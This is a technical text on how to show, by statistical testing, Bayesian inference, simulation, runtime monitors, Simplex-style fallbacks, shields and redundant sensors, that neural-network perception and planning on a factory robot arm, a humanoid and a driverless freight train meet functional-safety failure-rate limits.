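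A team that stops at 6 million approaches with one miss can claim only that the network has at most one miss in 1.26 million. It also can't extend the test to 9.5 million and then claim 95 percent confidence that the network meets the limit, because the network would have had two chances to pass. A network exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. The team therefore has to choose its stopping rule before it starts. If it retrains the network to fix the miss, it has to restart the count from zero, because the retrained network is a new one.

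The zero-failure test also rejects many networks that meet the requirement. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 6 million approaches without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance of passing, a network needs a miss rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

### A formula for sensors

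IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for sensors that protect people, also converts the hourly limit into a limit per demand. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, give the formula as:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that a measurement is within its safe tolerance, L is the hourly limit on dangerous failures, and D is the number of demands per hour. With L = 10⁻⁶ and D = 2, the arm's sensor may be wrong in at most one approach in two million, as before. The specification also defines performance classes from A to F. Class E, which Morikawa and Matsubara match to SIL 3, allows a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The formula gives the same figure when L = 10⁻⁷ and D = 4.

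Morikawa and Matsubara propose using the formula for a network that measures distance. In their example, the errors follow a normal distribution, so an engineer can calculate P from the spread of the errors. For the arm's position error to exceed 50 mm no more than once in two million measurements, the standard deviation has to be below about 10 mm. A few hundred measurements are enough to check that, but the method assumes that the normal distribution still applies to errors far larger than any the engineer has observed. It also leaves out people the network fails to detect, since it reports no position for them. Morikawa and Matsubara note the lack of experience with the method.

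### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Two 1993 papers made the standard case against demonstrating extreme reliability by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. An engineer testing 10,000 such computers at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

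Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing. Combining several separately written programs doesn't help either, because showing that they rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program rarely fails. Butler and Finelli disliked both options they saw, which were to lower the requirement to something testable or to give up measuring reliability by experiment.

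In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the system an even chance of running for a billion more. They also found diminishing returns from debugging. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Later bugs cause failures less often, so testers take longer to find them and gain less by removing them.

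These arguments are strongest for aircraft. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and "moderate" for rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, which puts PL d in the moderate range and PL e in the ultrareliable range. A thousand arms running day and night would accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days and 30 million in 3.4 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, while IEC 61508-7 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

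### Why images are not separate tests

The arm's camera takes 72,000 images an hour, so it collects 6 million in three and a half days. Only about 167 approaches occur in that time, and if the network detects all of them, the results support an upper limit of one miss in 56 approaches. A developer who treated each image as a separate test might wrongly claim to have met the target within a week.

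The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials, but both successes and misses cluster in successive images. How strongly errors cluster depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat location errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one image to the next, because the interference keeps changing. Errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car persist, because the surface stays the same.

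A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much information grouped data contain:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two images of the same group. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 images from 150 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and provides roughly 40 images. Treating each scene as a group, the images are equivalent to about 1,200 independent tests if ρ is 0.1, about 290 if ρ is 0.5, and 150 if ρ is 1.

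To estimate how uncertain its results are, the paper draws 150 scenes at random with repeats, keeps all the images of each scene drawn, and repeats this 2,000 times. The variation between these samples shows how much the result depends on which scenes were in the collection. This works for common errors, but it gives no bound on a failure that never occurred. If none of the 150 original scenes contains a miss, none of the 2,000 samples will either, and the estimated range is zero to zero. The zero-failure rule gives a more realistic upper limit of about 2 percent per scene.

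Similar images also make a test less reliable when one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, because the network has already trained on nearly the same image. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026). That study of laser-based object detection divides its data by whole scenes or drives instead of single frames.

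Images taken close together on a drive are correlated, so Gottschalk and colleagues count only one image for every 1 to 10 metres driven. Even in their best case, showing that an automated car's perception is good enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, the labels would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their inputs are admittedly guesses, including the requirement that automated cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

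Counting approaches only partly solves the problem for the arm, because approaches by the same worker can be correlated. If the factory has 30 workers, 6 million approaches mean 200,000 per worker, mostly in the same few sets of overalls. Even if the correlation between two approaches by the same worker is only 0.01, the formula reduces 6 million approaches to about 3,000 independent ones, which support a limit of one miss in 1,000. Testing with more people would therefore lower this limit more than adding repetitions by the same workers.

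### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, perhaps from experience with similar networks or from earlier test stages. Bayesian statistics lets them include this evidence by stating a degree of belief before the test, which the result then raises or lowers.

Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong a prior belief this requires. In the simplest version of their formula, a test of t hours without failure adds t hours to the time the observer gives the system an even chance of running without failure. An observer who wants to reach a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore believe in 999,000 before the test. They doubted that a good development process could justify such a belief. If a method has produced an adequate system in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance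 that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 percent after ten successes.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer doesn't have to describe a complete set of beliefs. It is enough to give a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal g. The method then considers every set of beliefs compatible with that statement and uses the most pessimistic one. If b is the required limit, the confidence after n clean, independent tests is:

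θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

Suppose the limit b for the arm is one miss in two million approaches and the goal g is one in 20 million. An engineer who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the arm meets the goal needs 1.7 million clean approaches to reach 95 percent confidence in the limit. An engineer who is 75 percent sure needs 4.1 million, and one who is 50 percent sure needs 6.5 million, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule. The shorter test is justified only if the 90 percent rests on evidence and not on enthusiasm for the network's design.

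Doubts about whether tests are independent can reduce confidence in a reliability estimate more than a weak prior does. In the extreme case, all tests succeed or fail together. A system that fails with a probability slightly above 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, however many there are, as Salako and Zhao show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Their method lets an engineer state how much they doubt independence instead of assuming it.

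Suppose the engineer with the 75 percent prior admits a 5 percent chance that the arm's approaches are positively correlated. In the worst case, confidence that the network meets the limit peaks at about 90 percent after 7 million clean approaches and never reaches 95. It then falls to about 43 percent after 60 million. A record that long without a miss would be surprising even for a network that meets the goal, since it should have missed about three people by then. More likely, the test is too easy or whoever checks the results overlooks misses.

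For the same reason, Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than no failures, because they show that the test can reveal a failure. Each failure still greatly increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. The collapse in confidence does not occur for very simple software if there is a reasonable chance that it contains no faults, as with some reactor protection systems. Salako and Zhao exclude machine-learning driving software from this exception because nobody can expect it to be perfect, and the same applies to the arm's network.

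Learning theory could in principle supply a prior without any earlier projects. Some theorems limit a network's error on new data to its error on the training data plus a term that depends on the network's complexity. Kaindl and Kramer propose using such limits when calculating a machine's hazard rate, but acknowledge that the limits are still orders of magnitude away from measured errors. The theorems also assume that the training data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer warn that their own procedure can break this assumption, because it adds difficult cases to the training data until the limit is low enough.

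### Staging approaches and counting use

Nobody is near the arm for most of the 3 million hours in the zero-failure calculation. A test team can skip those hours by having people walk into the zone one after another. At ten seconds per approach, 6 million approaches would take 1.9 years of continuous testing at one site, or about ten weeks at ten sites.

Butler and Finelli showed that this kind of acceleration works only for systems that rarely have to act. They assumed that a test takes a tenth of a second and that the target is again 10⁻⁹ for ten hours. A flight computer with ten inputs a second then needs over a million years of testing, but a system with one input a month needs 16 days. The arm has a new image to process every twentieth of a second but a new approach only every half hour, so staging saves time by producing more approaches, not just more images.

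The method assumes that staged approaches resemble real ones. Volunteers who know they are in a test tend to walk in upright, at a steady pace and empty-handed. They also get tired and repeat their movements, and using only a few dozen of them creates the same correlation problem as with the 30 workers. Varying clothes, loads and lighting between approaches helps, but the team then has to know how often each combination occurs in the factory.

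Collecting data during normal use avoids the artificial behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer installs the network on a thousand arms that a conventional laser scanner already protects. The network's output is recorded but has no effect on the arm, and the scanner shows when somebody entered. At two approaches an hour per arm, the fleet reaches 6 million approaches in 125 days without exposing anybody to the network's mistakes. The calculation assumes that all the arms run the same network, that the thousand sites resemble those where its output will later control the arm, and that someone checks every disagreement between scanner and network. If the comparison overlooks half the misses, the true miss rate can be twice the calculated limit.

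Kaindl and Kramer describe an appendix to part 7 of IEC 61508 under which software built for SIL 1 may qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use, provided the software is exactly the same throughout. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a manufacturer relying on past use of a learned component therefore cannot retrain the network or move it to a new chip without losing the evidence.

### Simulating rare misses

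A simulator can produce approaches much faster than volunteers can, and it can concentrate on the difficult ones. With importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common than in reality, then gives each result from those conditions less weight to compensate. If workers crouch in a fifth of the test approaches but in only one in 500 real ones, each miss of a crouching worker counts as a hundredth of a miss.

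Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure known difficulties. If the network missed only crouching workers, who appear in one approach in 500, it could miss one in 4,000 of them and still stay within one miss in two million approaches overall. Some 12,000 crouching approaches without a miss would show that, instead of 6 million ordinary ones. But the assumption that the network misses only crouching workers needs separate evidence. The other approaches could contain a rare failure that nobody thought of, and the 12,000 tests would not reveal it.

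Another method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into steps that are each more common. Suppose the network misses the person in the first image in one simulated approach in 1,000. The simulator copies those approaches and continues each copy with small random changes in the person's movement. In one of 40 copies, the second image also fails, and after another round of copying, the third fails in one of 50. The estimated chance of missing the whole approach is:

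1/1,000 × 1/40 × 1/50 = 1/2,000,000

About a hundred thousand simulated approaches may be enough, whereas ordinary simulation would need many millions. Bensalem and colleagues mention a similar use of splitting to estimate how often small changes to an image mislead a network. For the arm, the method works well when misses develop gradually, for instance as a worker turns away from the camera. It can go wrong if the main cause is fixed from the start, such as the colour of the overalls, because all copies of an approach share it and a few unusual starting approaches then determine the whole result.

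Both methods measure the miss rate in the simulator. Bensalem and colleagues warn that even photo-realistic images may differ from real ones in details that people don't notice but the network depends on. The simulator may also leave out whole situations. For example, sunlight reflected from a wet floor might make the network miss one real approach in a million, so the real miss rate would be at least twice the arm's limit. A simulator that cannot produce such reflections would not reveal these misses, even over a billion approaches.

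TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) therefore calls for evidence that simulated and real results agree, an assessment of the risk from the simulator's inaccuracies, and physical tests, partly because these include effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. The team could stage a few thousand approaches in the factory, reproduce each one in the simulator and compare how soon the network detects the person. Good agreement would support the simulator for common situations, but a few thousand real approaches would almost certainly include no example of the one-in-a-million situation to compare.

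### Asking less of the network

Butler and Finelli's unpopular option of lowering the requirement is often the practical one. Fraunhofer IPA's undated project description *ML4Safety* states that current machine-learning methods don't reach the low error rates of safety-critical software, and gives robots that work beside people as an example. Testing 3,000 independent approaches without a miss would be enough if the network had to detect only 999 of every 1,000 approaching people. Another safeguard would have to protect anyone the network misses, and it must not fail in the same situations as the network.

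The factory can also reduce the number of approaches by moving the finished parts to a shelf outside the zone. If workers then enter only once a day, the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in about 42,000 approaches. The test then needs 125,000 approaches without a miss, which one site can stage in about two weeks. This assumes that workers keep using the shelf and don't return to an old shortcut across the zone, which a counter at the edge of the zone can check.

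### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold so that a network's error rate has a known limit, even if its scores are badly calibrated. For the arm, the procedure would be:

1. Record 999 approaches that played no part in training.
2. For each one, note the highest score the network gave the person in the first three images.
3. Sort the 999 scores and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.

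The next person then has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the new approach is no different in kind from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten.

This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that every possible order of the 1,000 approaches must be equally likely. Independent approaches from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. Successive video images violate it because neighbouring images resemble each other. A sequence of 999 summer approaches followed by one winter approach also violates it, because the winter approach always comes last.

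The 1 percent is also an average over everyone who approaches. If one worker in 100 crouches, the network could miss every crouching worker and still satisfy the guarantee. The team can calibrate a separate threshold for crouching workers, but this requires enough recordings of them, and the network has to select the correct threshold for each person.

Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data, at least 1,999,999 recorded approaches for a limit of one miss in two million, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. This is fewer than the 6 million that the zero-failure rule requires because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of recordings the team might have collected, whereas the zero-failure rule gives 95 percent confidence in the particular network tested. That threshold may also be so low that the arm stops for every trolley and shadow.

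### When the factory changes

All these calculations assume that the network will meet the same mix of inputs in use as in the test. A change in that mix, called distribution shift, can raise the failure rate even if the network stays the same. Suppose the network misses one approach in 10 million in good light and one in 100,000 in poor light. If 1 percent of approaches are in poor light, the overall rate is one in 5 million, well within the PL d limit. The factory then adds a night shift, and the share in poor light rises to 10 percent. The overall rate becomes one in about 920,000, more than twice the limit.

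An engineer who has tested each condition separately can recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of conditions changes. That isn't possible for conditions that never occurred in the test, such as new reflective vests or steam from a new washing machine. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. They saw no way to convert results from one environment to another, because nobody could measure how much more demanding the second one was.

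Large public data sets contain little independent evidence about individual conditions such as rain, even when they include thousands of images. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examines whether performance targets chosen in one condition still apply after a change of weather, or after a change of both data set and detector. Few of the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes have rain, so the part used for testing contains only 9 to 12 rain scenes. If a component has no failures in 12 such scenes, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 22 percent per rain scene, at 95 percent confidence.

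TR 5469 recommends collecting performance data during operation and intervening when the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold. For the arm, counting misses would reveal such a change far too late. If a shift in conditions raised the miss rate to ten times the limit, one arm with two approaches an hour would miss a person about once in 11 years. Even a fleet of a thousand arms would miss someone only about every four days, and the factories would have to recognise each miss. Instruments can continuously track the light level, the amount of steam and the number of people in view, which change long before the miss count does.

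## Monitors, fallback and redundancy around a learned component

A light meter that stops the arm when the factory gets too dark is a simple runtime monitor. It is separate from the network, measures the machine's operating conditions, and triggers a safe reaction when they are about to leave the permitted range. Designers like monitors because they can reduce what has to be proved about the network. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the usual arrangement, in which a sufficiently independent monitor allows the learned component to count as not safety-related, and engineers build the monitor to the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed.

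Several other parts of the arm are easy to confuse with a monitor:

- The planning network is the component under guard. It chooses the arm's movements.
- A runtime monitor compares the arm's speed with its distance from the nearest person and applies the brakes when the distance becomes too short.
- A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each camera image with the training images. It can flag an unusual image, but it doesn't determine whether anyone is in danger.
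- A redundant channel does the same job as an existing one. For example, a second camera and network could also look for people, and the arm would stop if either network found one.

### Handing control to a simpler program

The best-known way to combine a learned controller with a monitor is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: a high-performance primary controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that detects imminent violations, and decision logic that selects which controller's commands to pass on. Engineers concentrate verification on everything except the primary controller.

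On the arm, the planning network is the primary controller, and the backup can be a few lines of code that apply the brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the primary controller. The braking code can't load castings, but an engineer can check the arm's stopping time and distance with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

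The switching rule is the difficult part, because the brakes can't help if the backup takes over too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. For the arm, these are the states in which the barrier function from the closed-loop proofs is zero or positive. When the arm is moving at 2 m/s and a worker is walking towards it, it needs a gap of 0.65 m, excluding the distance covered during the reaction time.

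A monitor that checks at intervals has to switch to the backup before the arm leaves the recoverable states. A common method adds a margin equal to the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks. Suppose the arm's top speed is 2 m/s, the planning network can accelerate it by up to 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds. The gap can shrink by 3.6 m/s, while acceleration can increase the required gap by 1.8 m/s. Between two checks, these changes total 0.27 m, so the backup takes over at 0.92 m. With 100 checks a second, it could take over at 0.70 m.

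This rule is slightly overcautious because an arm already at its top speed cannot accelerate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that such precomputed rules need very little computing time but become conservative when the underlying certificate is restrictive. Calculating the possible motions while the machine runs can be less conservative but takes more computation.

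*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. The architecture checks commands while the machine runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

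The designer also has to decide when the primary controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this happens once the machine is safe and stable again. The return needs a larger gap than the switch to the fallback, because if both used the same gap, a robot near the boundary could switch back and forth many times a second. The arm avoids this repeated switching by waiting for someone to press reset.

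### Moving only while a stop is still possible

In robotics, speed and separation monitoring means stopping a robot before a person can reach it. The arm's fixed inner zone is a basic form of this. The zone has to be large enough for the arm's highest speed and heaviest load, even when the arm is moving slowly and carrying nothing.

A system that continuously measures the arm's speed and the person's position can adjust the required distance between them. At 2 m/s, the arm needs 1.55 m, including a quarter of a second of reaction time. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only 0.64 m, before allowances for the person's outstretched arms and measurement error. The arm can therefore keep working slowly near a person and speed up when the person leaves.

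A shield applies the same principle to each small step of a movement. In Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, a network that learned by trial and error in simulation chooses a robot arm's next target about five times a second. The shield works much faster, at around 250 checks a second:

1. It plans one short step towards the target, followed by a full stop.
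2. It calculates all the space the robot could sweep through during that time, and all the space a person could reach if no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step.
4. If they do overlap, the robot carries out the stop that the shield verified in the previous check.

The robot starts from a standstill and takes each step only if a verified stop can follow it, so it can always stop before contact, whatever target the network chooses. The guarantee assumes that the system knows the person's position to within a stated error and that the person doesn't exceed the speed limit. Someone may still walk into the stationary robot, which the method treats as harmless.

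### How much work the robot still gets done

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of a robot arm under different safeguards. A motion-tracking system recorded six people as they each did five jobs at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes per job while the robot stood still. The researchers then replayed the 30 recordings against a simulated robot that moved back and forth between two positions on the same table. They measured how much of its path the robot covered compared with a robot that had no safeguard.

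| Safeguard | Share of the path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Allow contact below an energy limit, always assuming the body part could be trapped | 82.3% |
| The same, with separate limits where the body part cannot be trapped | 92.6% |

The figures are for a blunt tool, and the bottom row shows the researchers' own method. It calculates whether a body part such as a hand could be caught between the robot and the table, and slows the robot until its energy is below the limit for that kind of contact. On a real robot, with a person doing the same jobs beside it, this method covered 93.7 percent of the path, compared with 55.9 percent for last-moment stopping. The researchers also made the robot collide with a force gauge 100 times, using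 four tool shapes and the limits for five body parts, and no measured force exceeded its limit.

The robot's movements followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how much a learned planner would achieve under the shield. A laboratory tracking system also supplied the people's positions, which the arm's camera network may get wrong. The comparison between safeguards is still useful, but the losses would be smaller for the arm because its workers spend about two minutes an hour in the zone, whereas the participants worked in the robot's space all the time.

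Allowing contact would help the arm very little. The laboratory robot had an effective mass of 4.3 kg on impact. If the arm and its casting had an effective mass of 100 kg, the arm would have to slow to less than 5 cm/s to stay within the 0.11-joule limit for a face. Even at the common speed limit of 0.25 m/s, it would carry 3.1 joules, almost twice the limit for a chest.

### When a monitor can replace proof about the network

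The argument for containing a learned component instead of verifying it has four premises:

1. The monitor is simpler than the component, so engineers can verify it by established methods.
2. The monitor can sense the hazard.
3. The machine can reach a safe state in time.
4. The monitor and the component do not fail together.

If all four conditions hold, the learned component's mistakes may reduce the machine's output but injure nobody. The designer can then assume the component is always wrong, and the monitor and backup together have to meet the full Performance Level.

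This approach works well for the hazard of excessive speed. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's speed, and a safety controller uses the brakes to stop the arm if the speed exceeds a fixed limit. None of this requires a neural network, and a bad plan from the planning network does not affect the measurement.

A simple monitor usually checks something cruder than the real danger. A low speed limit is easy to enforce, but it slows the robot arm even when nobody is near. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so heavily that its behaviour mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for using machine learning. A shield is less restrictive, but it needs a much longer program and accurate positions for every part of the body.

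Whether the machine can stop in time depends on the switching rule, which has to leave enough room for braking.

Components drawn as separate boxes on a circuit diagram can still fail together. Morikawa and Matsubara call for an analysis of both common causes and failures that spread from one component to another. A shared power supply is an example of a common cause. A failure could spread if the network and the monitor ran on the same processor and the network used so much computing time that the monitor missed its deadline.

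### When the monitor has to find people

Errors in the arm's camera network are much harder to contain than errors in its planning network, because a monitor meant to catch the camera network's misses must itself detect a person in the zone. If the monitor takes people's positions from the same network, it has no position for a person the network misses, and the arm keeps moving.

A monitor with its own camera and network is a redundant channel. Its network is as hard to verify as the original and may miss the same people, so adding it doesn't restore the safety argument. Its value depends on how often the two networks fail together.

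A conventional laser scanner avoids this problem because it responds to any sufficiently large object, but it also stops the arm for every trolley.

Letting the network cancel a scanner stop when it recognises a trolley would put the network back inside the safety function, and the designer would again need evidence about its failure rate. A worker whom the network mistook for a trolley, or who was crouching behind one, would have no protection.

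Without that authority, the network can still slow the arm or steer it away when someone approaches, so that people leave before the scanner has to stop the arm. If the network misses someone, the scanner stops the arm as usual. The designer has to size the scanner's zone for full speed, because the network may fail to slow the arm. This arrangement reduces the number of stops but not the floor space required.

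### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a study of a humanoid robot, a machine with no simple safe state. They had a Unitree G1, a commercial two-legged robot, carry small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side.

When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, late and corrupted messages. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and instructs the balancing controller to bring the robot to a standing halt. The robot then waits for a manual reset.

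The part of this chain outside the robot is conventional. The light curtain doesn't need to recognise people, and engineers can calculate the failure rates of the curtain and the safety controller. In the Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, two contactors at the end of the chain cut the power. The humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so it has no contactors. It relies instead on an onboard computer without a safety rating and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing controller, and nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for either.

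Without those two figures, the chain has no total failure rate and no Performance Level, and Ding and colleagues claim neither for the complete robot. They conclude that established methods can assess the external chain, and that the gap in certification is the robot's own reaction to the stop command. They also fitted an obstacle stop that uses the robot's onboard laser sensor, but did not count it in the safety argument because they had not established its independence or its Performance Level.

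The robot's reaction also takes up most of the stopping time. In the worst case, the curtain, the safety controller and the radio link need about 0.1 seconds and the onboard program another 0.02. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. If the total is 1.1 seconds, a person can walk 1.8 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. If the radio link fails at that moment, a timer on the robot triggers the stop after up to 0.192 seconds, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds and adds about 0.25 m to the distance.

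A walking robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it has to put that foot down first, and braking too hard can topple it. The separation distance therefore has to allow for a stop that starts at the worst moment of a stride.

The researchers interrupted the radio link in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true rate of falls during such stops could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers left needless stops and the stopping distance at different speeds to later work.

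A humanoid can still be dangerous after a successful stop, because it has to keep balancing and can fall if its software crashes or a motor fails. A braked arm, by contrast, stays still without power or computation. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely. The monitor may prevent some falls, but its predictions don't establish the rate of dangerous failures.

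A designer could instead make the fall harmless, for instance with an overhead tether or by keeping people farther away than the robot can fall. Cutting the power would then be safe again, at least for the people nearby, but the robot would lose some of the freedom of movement that is the main reason for giving it legs.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can stop the arm when the camera delivers an image unlike the training data. ISO/IEC describes several designs. The detector can examine the image itself or the strength of the activations inside the network. It can also run several separately trained networks on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. Alternatively, a second, simpler network can learn to predict how reliable the main network's output is. The main network's own confidence score is unreliable without careful calibration, because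 classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

A detector that flags unfamiliar images can miss the network's errors and flag images that the network handles correctly. The network may miss a worker in a grey overall in front of a grey pallet, and the detector may not respond because the picture is fairly ordinary. A new yellow cabinet may make every image unfamiliar while the network still finds people well.

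Miss rates for these detectors mean little without the false alarm rate. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. At the arm's 72,000 images an hour, rejecting 5 percent of familiar images would cause 3,600 false alarms an hour. To keep false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, the detector may reject only one familiar image in 576,000. At that setting it will accept more unfamiliar images than it did in the published test. ISO/IEC recommends considering the performance benchmarks of different monitors but gives no miss rates or limits on them.

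For the arm, the important figure is how often the detector fails to respond when the network misses a person. If the network misses one approach in 10,000, the detector must respond to at least 199 of every 200 misses to keep unprotected approaches to one in two million. To show this with 95 percent confidence under the zero-failure rule, an engineer needs about 600 missed approaches, and the detector must respond to all of them.

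At one miss per 10,000 approaches, collecting those 600 cases takes 6 million approaches, exactly as many as testing the network alone against the original target. The detector may make the arm much safer, but it doesn't make that safety easier to demonstrate. A team can produce misses faster by using steam, tarpaulins and unusual clothing, but the result then covers only the conditions the team thought of.

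### Why two networks may be little better than one

With two cameras and two networks, the arm can stop as soon as either network detects someone. If each network misses one approach in 2,000 and the misses are independent, both would miss the same approach once in 4 million approaches, which is half the limit of one in 2 million.

If each network misses 10 percent of the people the other misses, both fail on one approach in 20,000, which is 200 times the rate calculated for independent misses. To stay within the limit, each network may miss at most one in 1,000 of the people the other misses.

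Two networks can miss the same person even if neither influences the other, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose 1 percent of approaches happen in steam, and each network misses one person in 20 in steam and one in 100,000 otherwise. Suppose also that the two networks' misses are independent within each condition.

| | Each network misses | Both networks miss |
|---|---|---|
| In steam | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |
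| In clear air | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Overall | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 40,000 |

Nearly all the misses happen in steam, so the networks miss the same approach about a hundred times more often than multiplying their overall miss rates would predict. That calculation gives one shared miss in almost 4 million approaches.

Developers can try to make redundant networks fail differently. ISO/IEC suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Morikawa and Matsubara propose at least three redundant components, each of which detects its own faults and shuts down without disturbing the others. They want the components either to use different kinds of input or to have different models, training data and development teams.

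A different kind of sensor helps most when it is unaffected by a condition that impairs both networks. If a sensor that steam doesn't affect replaced one of the networks and missed one approach in 2,000 in all conditions, the pair would miss about one in 4 million. Steam would still impair a camera network built by a second team. Even different kinds of sensor can fail together, for example when a stack of pallets hides a worker from both.

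### Six channels on a freight train

The quantitative argument in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) depends almost entirely on redundancy. Its example is a driverless freight train that uses cameras to detect obstacles on the track. The detector has three modules, each containing a neural network and a conventional image-processing program with separate cameras. The networks are trained differently, and the conventional programs also differ between modules. The train brakes unless all six channels report a clear track.

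In their example, each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, and the train meets an obstacle or has degraded images twice in 24 hours. The calculation is:

- One module misses an obstacle: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Dangerous failures per hour: 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

A detector whose channels each miss one obstacle in 25 appears to beat the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by a factor of almost 300. A single module would have 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the single module because of an arithmetic slip, but its figure for the full detector is the same as the one used here.

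The result comes from multiplying six miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it, such as a dark tree trunk across the track at dusk. The train then has at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 83 times the limit. To stay within the limit, such shared misses must occur for fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. A test would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles to show this, and one train would take over 3,400 years to encounter that many.

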